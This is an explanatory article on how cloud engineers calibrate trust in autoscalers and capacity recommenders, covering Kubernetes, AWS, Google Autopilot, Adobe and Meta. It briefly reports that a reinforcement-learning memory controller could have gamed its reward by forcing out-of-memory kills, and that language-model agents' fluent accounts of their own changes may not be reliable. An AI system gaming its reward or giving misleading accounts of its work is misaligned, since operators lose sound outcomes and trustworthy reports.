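# Trust calibration between operators and automated resource-allocation systems in cloud infrastructure

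## What do automated resource-allocation systems decide, and who has to trust them?

Cloud platforms rent out computing capacity from large shared data centres, and software now decides much of how that capacity is divided. A resource-allocation system sets or recommends how many servers, processor cores and gigabytes of memory an application gets. The people who have to trust it are mostly engineers who keep services running and teams whose applications receive the capacity. They have to judge when to accept the system's figure, when to overrule it and when to switch the system off. Trust calibration means matching their trust in the system to its actual reliability. It is unclear whether explanations help them judge correctly or only make them more confident. Few researchers have studied this question with cloud engineers, and much of the evidence comes from other professions and laboratory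 volunteers.

### Limits, slack and the cost of a wrong figure

A web shop whose traffic triples on sale days might run ten identical copies of its software on an ordinary day, each in a container, which is a walled-off share of a machine. The team that owns the shop has to set a limit for each copy. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020), a paper on the autoscaler that Google uses on its internal cloud, defines the limit as the most processor time or memory that a job may normally consume. If the team sets the limit at one processor core and 2 gigabytes of memory, and each copy uses at most 1.2 gigabytes, the remaining 0.8 gigabytes is slack, the difference between the limit and actual use. Across ten copies, the shop pays for 8 gigabytes of memory it doesn't use.

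On sale day each copy receives three times its usual work, and the processor and memory limits have different effects. *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, from Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running containers, describes both. A copy that reaches its processor limit keeps running, but the operating system rations its processor time (throttling), and shoppers see slow pages. If a copy exceeds its memory limit, the operating system may stop it by force (an out-of-memory kill). It does so only when it detects memory pressure, so a limit that is too low can go unnoticed until a busy day. Rzadca and colleagues treat the loss of one copy as routine because its traffic moves to the others, but on sale day the other nine copies of the shop are already full.

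Engineers usually judge the result against a service-level objective, a stated target for service quality. Rzadca and colleagues give the example of answering 95% of requests within 50 milliseconds. A service that is short of resources can miss such a target by a wide margin. In an example published by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, demand jumped at the start of the hour, an autoscaler that reacts to load lagged behind, and response times reached 35 seconds during the first five minutes.

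Excess capacity does not harm the people using a service, but it costs money every hour. Pavlenko, Cahoon and colleagues (2024) examined Microsoft's Kubernetes-based database services and found that many customers consistently bought enough for their peak load and passed up the savings from scaling down afterwards. Rzadca and colleagues cite an analysis of a month of jobs in one Google cluster, where average memory utilisation was 50%. They consider it rational for an individual user to reserve extra capacity. Google charges its internal teams for what they reserve, whether or not they use it, and counts the reservation against a quota, but both measures have had limited effect because the harm from too small a limit typically far outweighs the saving. An owner who accepts a system's proposal to cut a limit therefore gives up a safety margin that they had reasons to keep.

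### How the systems decide

An autoscaler is a resource-allocation system that changes capacity while the application runs, either by adding or removing copies (horizontal scaling) or by resizing each copy (vertical scaling). Both kinds can use methods that range from a one-line formula to a language model, and decisions become harder for an outsider to reconstruct as the methods become more complex.

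Threshold rules are the easiest to follow. In the plainest version, which Quattrocchi, Incerto and colleagues, in *Autoscaling Solutions for Cloud Applications under Dynamic Workloads*, found at both AWS and Microsoft Azure, a user writes a condition such as "processor use below 80%" and an action, such as adding a server, that follows when the condition fails. The Kubernetes Horizontal Pod Autoscaler needs only a target value. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives the rule:

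desired copies = current copies × (observed metric ÷ target), rounded up

Suppose the shop's target is 100 page views per second for each copy. On sale day the ten copies receive 300 each, so the rule calls for 10 × 300 ÷ 100 = 30 copies. By default, the autoscaler repeats the calculation every 15 seconds and can at most double a group of ten in that time, so the shop goes to 20 copies and then to 30. If page views per copy are within 10% of the target, the autoscaler changes nothing. When traffic falls, it uses the highest number of copies it has calculated in the previous five minutes, to avoid removing copies it may soon need again.

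Even this rule can produce a figure that looks wrong. Suppose the shop had chosen processor use as its metric, with a target of 60% of one core per copy and a limit of one core per copy. Sale-day demand comes to 180% per copy, but throttling holds measured use at 100%. The rule then gives 10 × 100 ÷ 60, or 17 copies after rounding, little more than half of what the shop needs. Once those 17 are ready and also running at their limit, the next calculation gives 29, and the count settles there. An engineer who knows the formula can work this out, but one who sees only "scaled to 17" during a sale might reasonably conclude that the autoscaler is broken.

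Cloud providers can also keep a simple method secret for commercial reasons. Quattrocchi and colleagues note that neither AWS nor Google discloses the algorithm behind its target-based scaling.

Threshold rules act only once performance has already degraded, according to Kumar, Verma and Buyya's survey, *Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud-Native and Federated Cloud-Edge Computing Environments* (2026). No setting fully removes this weakness. Forecasting systems try to add capacity before the load arrives. AWS's *How Application Auto Scaling predictive scaling works* describes a system that looks for patterns in up to 14 days of data, produces an hourly forecast for the next 48 hours and updates it every six hours. If the shop holds a sale every Friday, two weeks of history contain two of them. But however good the model is, it will miss a sale that the marketing department came up with this morning,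 because the history contains no sign of it. An engineer therefore needs to know about the shop as well as the software to judge a forecast.

In reinforcement learning, designers specify a reward instead of writing the decision rule, and a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *VERA*, Pramono, Ren and Peng (2026) trained such a program to adjust memory limits for scientific and machine-learning jobs. Every two seconds it takes in 14 numbers, including current memory use, the recent trend and the peak so far, and can then raise or lower the limit by up to 10%. The reward is highest when the job uses about 87% of its limit, and a memory shortage brings a heavy penalty. The designers also had to end each training run at the first out-of-memory kill, because otherwise the program could have increased its reward by cutting memory sharply, causing a kill, and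 then collecting rewards for efficiency. Reading the reward function is therefore not enough to predict how the program will behave.

In tests on a live cluster, with 100 runs for each version of the program, VERA recovered 31.6% of the spare memory with at most one out-of-memory kill. The standard Kubernetes Vertical Pod Autoscaler, which takes the 90th percentile of memory use over eight days and adds 15%, would have raised memory on average and still recommended too little in 30 runs. The test was hard for the autoscaler because it learns from past use and these jobs were running for the first time. But an engineer can check the autoscaler's formula with a calculator, and VERA offers no comparable account of its decisions.

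Language-model agents are the newest and least constrained kind of automated resource-allocation system. They read logs and measurements, write a diagnosis, and then issue commands through the same tools that engineers use. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent (SRE is site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services up) can run almost any Azure command, including one that resizes a server. Microsoft presents the agent's flexibility as an advantage over scripts, since it may respond to the same symptom with a restart on one occasion and more capacity on another. This flexibility also makes the agent's next decision harder to predict from its last. Two research systems in the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) go further. KubeIntellect gives its agents the full Kubernetes interface and lets them build new tools on demand, and Autopoiesis uses a language model to rewrite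 a running service's scheduling policies as conditions change. Language-model agents also produce fluent accounts of what they did, and an operator has to judge whether the account is reliable separately from whether the change was sound.

Operators have little public evidence from real use to go on. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, catalogued 408 studies of autoscaling of all kinds and could determine the test setting for 234 of them:

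| Test setting | Studies | Share of the 234 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 39 | 17% |
| Prototype or test cluster | 162 | 69% |
| Data from production systems | 26 | 11% |
| Deployment in production | 7 | 3% |

Among the studies that Balasubramanian examined more closely, two reported resource savings of 10% to 20% from predictive scaling in deployments at Alibaba. Studies of learned autoscalers reported larger gains, but only on test clusters or replays of recorded traffic. The counts are rough because a single author coded the studies from their abstracts with a language model's help, and the setting of 174 studies remained unknown. Learned systems do run in production. One of the two main algorithms in Google's Autopilot borrows ideas from reinforcement learning, and Google was using it across its own fleet by 2020. Engineers elsewhere mostly lack published records of how learned autoscalers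 behave on other organizations' live services.

### How much the system may do alone

How a system makes decisions does not determine whether it has the authority to carry them out. A language model can be limited to giving advice, while a one-line formula can have full control of a shop's capacity.

| Level of authority | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend only | The system publishes a figure and a person makes any change | AWS predictive scaling in forecast-only mode |
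| Act after approval | The system proposes a change and waits for a person's answer | Azure SRE Agent in Review mode |
| Act within bounds | The system changes capacity by itself inside a range that people have set | Horizontal Pod Autoscaler with a minimum and maximum number of copies |
| Act freely | The system makes any change that its access rights allow | Azure SRE Agent in Autonomous mode with broad access rights |

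Bounds take several forms. AWS's *PredictiveScalingConfiguration* specifies that predictive scaling starts in forecast-only mode unless the user chooses otherwise. Even when active, it may add servers but never remove them, which AWS says prevents an inexact forecast from leaving an application with less capacity than it had. VERA may not raise memory above twice the operator's original limit. The last row of the table is rarely absolute either, since Microsoft blocks its agent from deleting anything in any mode. Bounds can also do damage. If someone capped the shop at 20 copies in a quiet month, the autoscaler will correctly calculate how many it needs on sale day but stop at 20, leaving the shop too slow to use.

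Human approval suits only slow decisions. A Horizontal Pod Autoscaler on its default setting makes 5,760 calculations a day for each application, too many for anyone to review one at a time. Instead, the operator chooses the metric, the target and the range in advance, and later has to notice if something has gone wrong.

It is not always obvious how much authority a system has. Microsoft's guidance on run modes lists Review as the default for the agent as a whole and recommends it for production incidents, but individual incident response plans default to Autonomous. An engineer who knows only the first default could believe that the agent will ask before it acts. The same guidance suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then granting autonomy for the kinds that people consistently approve. Consistent approval is a fair sign that people trust the agent, but it is weaker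 evidence that the agent was right, particularly if the reviewers were tired.

### Who bears the consequences

The application owner, here the team behind the web shop, is responsible for both performance and cost, but usually answers more for performance because failed sales are more visible than idle memory. The on-call engineer, who responds to alarms, may have to fix a change that no colleague made, in the middle of the night, and can lose time working out whether the autoscaler is causing the problem or correcting it. A platform team runs the autoscaler for everyone. It benefits most from wide adoption and is the most accountable if one bad rule cuts resources for hundreds of applications at once. It also has to arbitrate between owners. Rzadca and colleagues describe how, at Google, raising one job's limits can push lower-priority work off the same machine, so giving the shop more resources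 may harm another application.

The finance team pays for spare capacity but generally cannot tell a prudent reserve from waste. End users are the ones waiting 35 seconds for a page, but they never see the allocation decision, so they have no opinion of the autoscaler to calibrate.

These groups can reasonably want different things from the same recommendation, which is one reason to distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a person's belief that the system will serve their goals when they are uncertain and exposed to harm. Reliance is whether they accept the system's decisions, override them or switch the system off. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the given situation, so an engineer might rightly trust a forecast on an ordinary Tuesday and distrust it before an unannounced sale. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong decision, as when the shop's owner lets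 the autoscaler cut memory the night before the sale because the past fortnight was quiet. Under-reliance is rejecting a right decision, as when the same owner keeps thirty copies running all year.

Operators can rely on a system they doubt. A platform engineer responsible for two thousand applications may have serious doubts about the autoscaler but leave it on because nobody could size that many applications by hand.

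## How can we tell whether an operator trusts such a system to the right degree?

To tell whether an operator trusts a system to the right degree, we need to know what the operator believes, what they do, and how often the system is right in the cases they face. Actions alone are not enough, because a platform engineer who doubts an autoscaler but leaves it on produces the same records as one who trusts it completely. Similarly, a service owner who refuses every proposed memory cut may be stubborn, or may have calculated that the service needs the memory. In cloud operations, the system's true reliability is usually the hardest of the three to find out.

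### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Much of the later research takes its terms from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that covers work on aircraft, ships and factories. In this account, trust is one of several influences on reliance, along with workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in their own skill.

Trust is poorly calibrated when it exceeds the system's capability, which Lee and See call overtrust, or falls short of it, which is distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene while a faulty navigation system took it off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators showed distrust when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

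An operator's trust can be well calibrated on average and still lead to poor decisions. Suppose the web shop's team uses three recommenders that are right 60%, 80% and 99% of the time, but expects each to be right about 80% of the time. The team's trust has poor resolution, because large differences in capability produce no difference in trust. Specificity describes how closely trust is tied to particular parts of the system and particular moments. A team with high functional specificity might accept an autoscaler's processor figures but check its memory figures. With high temporal specificity, it would also watch the autoscaler more closely before an unannounced sale.

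Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that trust can rest on: a system's performance, the process by which it works, and its intended purpose. For the shop, these would be how many out-of-memory kills followed past recommendations, what formula produced those recommendations, and whether the platform team wanted to protect applications or reduce the bill. An explanation of a single decision mostly covers process. Lee and See warn that making information available does not ensure appropriate trust, since its presentation also has to suit the way people come to trust things.

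In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two behaviours that can result from badly matched trust. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often overlook the rarity of the event they want to detect. Suppose a detector catches every coming memory shortage and gives a false warning in only 1% of the checks when nothing is wrong. If one check in 1,000 precedes a real shortage, those 1,000 checks produce one true warning and about ten false ones, so an engineer who learns to ignore the detector is responding to a real problem with it. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who must work with the result. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

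### Comparing reported trust with behaviour at work

Most studies of trust in automation take place in laboratories, but researchers have compared trust and use among professional railway signallers in Britain. The signallers use software that sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. The software does not show its next choice in advance. A signaller can set a route before it does, block it on one stretch of track, or switch it off, much as an operator can restrict or disable an autoscaler.

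The researchers watched 21 signallers in 90-minute sessions, noted what each was doing every five seconds, and asked them to rate 19 statements about the software. Traffic at each workstation was nearly the same at the same time each day, so the researchers could compare signallers doing similar work. Signallers spent between 1% and 19% of their time intervening. Those who intervened the least agreed more strongly that they trusted the software and understood how it worked. Time spent monitoring was unrelated to any of the answers.

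The groups had only five to eight people each, and the researchers compared their answers to 19 statements across three kinds of activity. Nine of the 57 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about three. A link between trust and intervention is plausible, but the evidence from any single statement is weak.

Even a firm link would not show whose trust was well calibrated, because the researchers did not record whether each intervention helped. A signaller who intervened often may have caught more mistakes or interfered needlessly. One signaller, watched twice at the same workstation on days without disruption, behaved very differently each time, and a questionnaire filled in once cannot explain that difference. All the signallers thought the software performed well in normal running, but they had little faith in it during disruption. Although their overall trust was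 neutral, only one chose not to use the software during a session. An overall score hides the distinction they drew between normal running and disruption, which may be a sensible one.

### When refusing a reliable recommender is correct

The right level of reliance also depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a recommender proposes a lower memory limit for the shop. If the proposal is right, it saves an amount S. If the new limit is too low and the shop fails, it costs L. Let p be the probability that the proposal is right. Refusing leaves everything as it was, so accepting pays only if the expected saving exceeds the expected loss:

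p × S > (1 − p) × L

Collecting the terms in p gives the acceptance rule:

p > L ÷ (L + S)

If a good cut saves S = $200 and a failure loses L = $20,000, the threshold is 20,000 ÷ 20,200, or 0.990, because one failure cancels the savings from a hundred good cuts. A recommender that is right 97% of the time falls below this threshold. Over a hundred recommendations, it would save 97 × $200 = $19,400 and lose 3 × $20,000 = $60,000. An owner who knows and believes the 97% figure and refuses all hundred has well-calibrated trust, and ends up $40,600 better off than a colleague who accepts them all, even though judging each case separately would count 97 of the refusals as under-reliance. This calculation does not show whether reluctant owners actually reason this way.

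The rule depends on reasonable estimates of S and L. If a saving recurs every month, S is the total over the time the limit will stay in place. A quick way to undo the change lowers L, which lowers the threshold. People can misjudge these amounts even when they are right about the system. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists inaccurate estimates of the value of the automated and manual options among three causes of misuse and disuse. For example, two engineers may agree that a recommender is 97% reliable but reach opposite decisions because one of them underestimates the cost of an outage.

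For a proposal to add memory, the costs are reversed. If the extra memory costs $200 when the shop doesn't need it and avoids a net loss of $20,000 when it does, then accepting is worthwhile if the chance that the shop needs it exceeds about 1%. The same owner can therefore reasonably accept nearly every increase and refuse nearly every cut from the same recommender.

An owner who can tell risky cuts from safer ones should judge each kind separately instead of using the recommender's average reliability. Suppose that of 1,000 proposed cuts, 950 are to applications with steady traffic and 50 are to applications with a sale coming up. Five of the 950 and 25 of the 50 are wrong, which makes the recommender right 97% of the time overall. Accepting all 1,000 loses $406,000, refusing them all changes nothing, and accepting only the 950 gains $89,000. That gain comes entirely from what Lee and See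 call resolution and specificity.

Operators can judge when to follow the system and when to override it only because its errors follow a pattern. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that nobody can pick out errors that occur at random. If all errors were random, the best policy would be to follow the system always or never, depending on whether it or the operator performs better on average. An explanation can help an operator decide which recommendations to follow only if it reveals something that distinguishes right ones from wrong ones.

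### Measuring whether people can tell right from wrong

Schemmer and colleagues devised a way to measure that ability. A person makes a decision alone, sees the system's advice, and then decides again. The researchers set aside the cases in which the first decision already agreed with the advice, because accepting advice to do what one had intended to do anyway is no evidence of reliance. They calculate two shares from the rest:

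relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was first wrong, the advice was right and the person switched ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was first right, the advice was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the advice was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. Neither is very informative alone, because someone who always defers to the system scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never defers scores the reverse.

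An invented example shows how the measures work. An owner receives 40 proposals to cut memory limits, of which 30 are right and 10 are wrong, and initially wants to keep the current limit every time. Before the recommender offers explanations, the owner ends up accepting 18 of the right proposals and 6 of the wrong ones. After it starts offering them, the owner accepts 24 of the right proposals and 8 of the wrong ones. The table uses the same prices as before and adds two simple policies for comparison.

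| Owner's behaviour | Right cuts accepted (of 30) | Wrong cuts accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 40) | Financial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | $0 |
| Before explanations | 18 | 6 | 22 | −$116,400 |
| After explanations | 24 | 8 | 26 | −$155,200 |
| Accepts everything | 30 | 10 | 30 | −$194,000 |

Explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 22 to 26 but make the financial result $38,800 worse, because six more good cuts bring in $1,200 while two more bad ones cost $40,000. The owner accepts 60% of both right and wrong proposals without explanations and 80% of both with them, so relative AI reliance rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and relative self-reliance falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The explanations therefore make the owner more likely to accept proposals but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The recommender is right in only 75% of cases,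 far below the 99% threshold, so the owner would do best financially to refuse every proposal, even though that policy produces the fewest correct decisions.

The rise in correct decisions follows from a general formula. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, proved that when a person cannot tell right advice from wrong and the system is right more than half the time, the expected share of correct decisions rises steadily with the share of advice accepted:

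share correct = share accepted × system's accuracy + share refused × (1 − system's accuracy)

When the advice is 75% accurate, accepting 60% of it gives 55% correct decisions and accepting 80% gives 65%, which are the 22 and 26 out of 40 in the table. Schoeffer and colleagues also discuss a score (F0.5) that penalizes accepting wrong advice more than refusing right advice. In the example, even that score improves from 0.71 to 0.76, because it weights the two errors far less unequally than 100 to 1. An evaluation of a resource-allocation system has to weight the errors by their actual costs.

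Real experiments have produced milder versions of this pattern. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw only the features behind the advice, and lower relative self-reliance than those who received no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not measurably help participants tell right advice from wrong.

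### What acceptance rates and questionnaires leave out

A platform team usually records how many recommendations people accept, but the acceptance rate doesn't show which recommendations were right. A team that wants its recommender used would probably be pleased by the rise from 60% to 80% in the invented example, whether or not those recommendations were right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found the same gap in two common measures: how often people agree with a system and how often they change their minds after seeing its advice. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so even those with better measures provide little direct evidence about engineers.

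Trust questionnaires can miss changes in how people rely on a system. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 paid online participants to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a program that was right on half of the reviews shown. One group also saw which words had influenced the program. Its relative AI reliance was 39%, against 30% in the group without explanations, but average trust was almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale. Participants who reported more trust tended to have higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning that they switched to the program's advice more often both when they should have and when they shouldn't.

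In this experiment, participants without explanations switched to right advice in 30% of the relevant cases and to wrong advice in 28%, so they could hardly tell right advice from wrong. With explanations, they switched in 39% and 31% of cases. The gap was wider, but the increase in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant, and the change in relative self-reliance was well within what chance could produce.

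People's reports of their own reliance also predict their behavior only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how far they relied on an AI system explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. A rating of five out of seven also cannot be compared with a reliability of 97%, because the scales differ. It would be more useful to ask an owner how many of the next hundred proposed cuts they expect to be safe. The answer leaves out part of what Lee and See mean by trust, but one can compare it with both the system's record and the acceptance threshold.

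### Outcomes that nobody sees

All of these comparisons require knowing which recommendations were right. The hotel-review researchers knew which reviews were fake. In production, an owner either changes a limit or leaves it, and nobody sees what the rejected setting would have done.

Suppose the shop's owner refuses a cut from 2 gigabytes to 1.4. If memory use then peaks at 1.2, the cut was probably safe. If it peaks at 1.6, the cut might still have been safe, because some programs fill spare memory with data they could discard. Processor records, by contrast, can understate demand, because throttling hides how much more a copy would have used. If the owner accepts the cut and a quiet month passes, the new limit may be sound, or there may have been no busy day to test it. If the shop does fail, it might have failed under the old limit too.

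The owner's choices also distort the record. The careful owner in the earlier example accepts 950 proposals and refuses the 50 that concern upcoming sales. The log of applied changes contains 945 successes and five failures, so the recommender appears to be right 99.5% of the time instead of 97%. If the platform team cites that figure to justify applying every recommendation automatically, a gain of $89,000 becomes a loss of $406,000.

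Showing that a recommender exceeds a high threshold takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that it exceeds the 0.990 threshold, an owner would need to see about 300 recommendations in a row without a failure, assuming its reliability stays constant. At one recommendation a week, that takes nearly six years. A short record can also make a person's judgment look better than it is. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated that someone who accepts seven of ten recommendations at random, from a system that is right on seven, has an 18% chance of doing better than the system alone.

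Schemmer and colleagues' measures are also hard to apply in production, because engineers usually see the recommendation before they have formed their own view. The existing limit could stand in for the owner's first decision, though a former colleague may have set it years ago. Asking engineers to write down a figure before they see the recommendation would solve that problem, but Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that deciding alone first may itself make people less likely to over-rely on advice.

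In a dry run, the system logs its decisions without applying them, so a team can compare every proposal with recorded demand, including proposals an owner would have refused. A dry run can't show how the application would have behaved under the proposed limit. The shop could test this by lowering the limit on one of its ten copies and leaving the other nine unchanged, at the risk of losing that one copy. The result would apply only to the traffic on the days of the test, which might not include a sale, since the next one could be a month away.

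## Why do application owners reject sound recommendations, and what has changed their minds?

Application owners are most reluctant to accept recommendations that cut capacity, usually because they fear an outage they would have to answer for. Several companies have described how they got owners to accept automated limits. Their accounts cover working engineers and live services, which research on trust rarely does, but almost all come from people who built or sell the system. None of the companies measured what owners believed before and after, so the accounts are much better evidence that reliance rose than that trust did.

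### Adobe's pilot

Researchers at Adobe built a recommender for the company's cloud applications and found that owners hesitated to lower their capacity on its advice. *Designing an Interactive Dashboard for Automated Cloud Resource Management* (Malik and Mahadik, 2020) describes a pilot with six teams that owned twenty applications. Until then, owners had set capacity entirely by hand. Each team saw charts of the processors and memory it had reserved, how much its applications had used, and how much the recommender proposed. According to Malik and Mahadik, owners were reluctant because they poorly understood how their applications used existing capacity and doubted that performance would hold up after a cut.

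The system's forecaster predicts an application's future use from its history, and its simulator works out how capacity would change over time under a given setting. The controller recommends the setting with the lowest weighted sum of wasted capacity and the number of times the application would have to scale. The owners feared shortages, which neither term directly counts. The designers allowed for shortages separately by aiming for slightly lower utilisation than the calculated optimum.

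Over about six months the researchers revised the prototype with engineering teams and project managers, and they condensed the feedback into seven design needs.

| Design need | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Add automation in stages | Owners applied each recommendation by hand, although full automation was possible |
| Study users' needs first | The recommender left a margin for error because owners cared most about uninterrupted service |
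| Make the system accountable | It logged every change and let owners undo it |
| Match automation to the available data | Usage data arrived a day late, so the system made at most one change a day, which gave owners time to check it |
| Explain where possible | Charts showed the gap between reserved and used capacity |
| Build trust through simulation | Owners could preview their capacity under the recommendation, alongside forecast demand |
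| Give appropriate controls | The researchers removed a slider that most owners ignored |

A slider let owners choose a total number of processors and see the effect on utilisation and cost. The researchers expected this experimenting to increase trust, but most owners left the slider at its preset value. The next version showed projected utilisation for the five nearest configurations, which owners found crowded and confusing. The final version calculates a single processor count and plots the result. It keeps the buttons for applying and undoing a recommendation, which Malik and Mahadik single out as the most important controls. These owners apparently cared more about being able to reject a recommendation than about exploring alternatives.

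Malik and Mahadik report that seeing the simulated capacity on the chart made owners more comfortable reducing their allocation. They do not report how many recommendations owners accepted or whether those turned out well, and they left company-wide deployment and measuring adoption to future work. The pilot is therefore good evidence of what worried six teams, but much weaker evidence that any of the seven measures addressed those worries.

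### Cuts that are safe on average

The Adobe pilot did not establish that its recommendations were sound, so the owners may have been right to hesitate. Bell, Carfi and colleagues (2026), in *CLOUDADV*, came closer to testing soundness, using seven rented servers in production. Their system forecasts demand and narrows the choice of server, and a language model then writes a recommendation for an engineer to review. It proposed cheaper servers for six of the seven, which would have reduced the monthly bill from about $1,503 to $708. The researchers compared the proposed sizes with 196 days of minute-by-minute records. On the worst server, demand exceeded the proposed capacity 1.5% of the time, or about two and a half hours a week.

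Rarer shortages could be more serious. For one server, the system proposed halving the processors and cutting memory from 16 gigabytes to 8, which would have saved $101 a month. Demand would have exceeded the new capacity in fewer than 0.1% of minutes, or less than five hours over 196 days. But when memory fell short, it was short by 3.6 gigabytes on average, enough to crash a program that really needed it. The change would have saved about $650 over that period, so a single crash that cost the business more than that would have made refusal the better choice.

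An engineer audited 17 of the recommendations and passed them all, but the audit mainly checked whether each one followed the sizing rules. A recommendation can follow the rules and still be too risky for a particular application, though seven servers are too few to show how often this happens. Bell and colleagues advise engineers to review cuts before acting on them, particularly cuts to memory.

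### How Autopilot sets a limit

Google had a much larger record with which to persuade its engineers. Its autoscaler, Autopilot, has two main ways of setting limits, which Rzadca and colleagues describe in detail. The simpler one, the moving-window recommender, calculates a statistic from past usage and gives older readings less weight:

weight of a reading = 2^(−age ÷ half-life)

Autopilot halves the weight of a processor reading every 12 hours and of a memory reading every 48 hours. Suppose the web shop ran on Autopilot and held a sale every Friday. A week after a sale, a memory reading from it has about 9% of the weight of a new one. A processor reading has less than 0.01%, so last week's sale has almost no effect on this week's processor limit. An owner who checks that limit on Thursday evening would see a figure based on a few quiet days and might well object. Google designed Autopilot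 to raise limits quickly when use climbs and to lower them slowly, but the owner still has to believe that it will raise them quickly enough.

For batch jobs, which have no user waiting, Autopilot bases the processor limit on average use. For services that answer users, it uses the 90th or 95th percentile of usage, weighted so that busy periods count more than quiet ones. Its memory limits are more cautious, based on the 98th percentile for most large jobs and the recent peak for jobs least able to tolerate an out-of-memory kill. It then adds a margin of 10% to 15%, less for large limits, and applies the highest recommendation of the past hour.

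The second recommender uses machine learning. It runs many simple models that differ in how fast they discount old readings and how much margin they add. For each job, it picks the model that would have had the lowest total penalty in the past. Penalties apply to usage above the limit, unused capacity below it, and changes to the limit or the model.

Rzadca and colleagues compared four groups of 5,000 jobs. Among owners who set memory limits by hand, some used hard limits, under which the system kills a copy of the job as soon as it exceeds the limit. Others used soft limits, which a copy may exceed until the machine runs short of memory.

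| How the limit is set | Average memory slack | Days without an out-of-memory kill | Kills per copy per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 98.7% | 0.069 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 97.5% | 0.019 |
| Autopilot, moving window | 31% | over 99.5% | 0.002 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | over 99.5% | 0.013 |

In Google's headline comparison, jobs using Autopilot's machine-learning recommender had 23% slack, against 46% for the better of the two manual groups. The Autopilot jobs also had fewer kills, although owners might expect tighter limits to cause more. Google did not assign jobs to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

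A second comparison followed 500 jobs that moved to Autopilot in the same month. Average slack fell from 75% in the month before to 20% in the month after, freeing as much memory as 1,708 machines hold. Job-days (one job running for one day) with at least one out-of-memory kill fell from 348 to 48, out of roughly 15,000 in each month. Some of that fall probably has another cause, since almost all of these jobs had hard limits before the move and Autopilot switches every job to soft limits, which may prevent kills by itself. The sample also leaves out any jobs that Google tried and failed to move, although Rzadca and colleagues report few such failures.

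### How Google introduced it

Google tested each new recommender in stages, starting with a simulation on recorded usage from a representative sample of jobs. Recorded usage cannot show how a live job would react to being throttled or killed, so engineers used the simulation only to decide whether the recommender was worth developing further. They then did a dry run on live data in production. At both stages they checked the averages and also examined the jobs on which the recommender performed worst, where they found programming errors and unintended effects.

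Google then ran A/B tests in which the new recommender set real limits for a small fraction of users in one cluster (a group of machines managed together). Even a complete failure was unlikely to be catastrophic, because traffic would move to other clusters. If the tests went well, Google extended the recommender to the rest of its machines one cluster at a time, several hours apart, and could reverse the change if something looked wrong.

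These tests mainly gave the Autopilot team reason to be confident. Google let owners see Autopilot's simulated limits on the standard monitoring dashboard, even for jobs whose limits they still set by hand. An owner could watch how Autopilot would have responded to daily peaks or a new software version without risking anything. In one example from Rzadca and colleagues, a new version of a program leaked memory, so its memory use rose steadily. At about 17:30 the system began killing copies of the program and paging the on-call engineer, who did not manage to raise the limit until 19:30. Autopilot's simulated limit rose with memory use. If that limit had been in force, it would probably have prevented the kills and given the engineers time to find the leak.

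An example like that could persuade a sceptical owner, because it involves the kind of problem the owner faces and shows the system adding memory. It is less useful for judging cuts, because a dry run cannot show how an application would behave under a lower limit.

Google also enrolled jobs by default. Once simulations and A/B tests had convinced the Autopilot team, it switched on the autoscaler for all new jobs and for existing jobs that together reserved no more than about ten machines' worth of capacity. The team told owners well in advance and let them opt out, and Rzadca and colleagues report practically no backlash. The team still needed owners' explicit consent to move large, high-priority production jobs.

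Some teams had better information than Autopilot. The load on Google's file servers, for example, depends almost entirely on the total size of the files they hold, which past processor use does not capture. Other teams had spent years refining their own autoscalers. Google let them keep their calculations as custom recommenders and use Autopilot to apply the results. Within three months, custom recommenders managed 13% of the resources in Google's fleet. This is strong evidence that teams liked the arrangement, but they were relying on their own calculations rather than Autopilot's.

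### Dry runs at Meta and Walmart

Meta has since used a similar sequence for a system that forecasts demand half an hour ahead. In *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling*, Gao, Poghosyan and colleagues (2026) report that engineers ran the system for two weeks alongside the model it would replace and compared the results every day. They then applied it to 10%, 50% and finally all of the company's web traffic, which saved 18,000 to 19,000 servers. Across the company, they introduced it to less critical services before more critical ones.

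A dry run suits forecasts particularly well because each one can be checked against the actual value half an hour later, whether or not anyone acted on it. Two weeks yield 672 forecasts for each workload, while an owner who receives one recommendation a week would need almost 13 years to collect as many. However, this comparison overstates the dry run's advantage, because successive forecasts resemble each other and two weeks may not include a sale.

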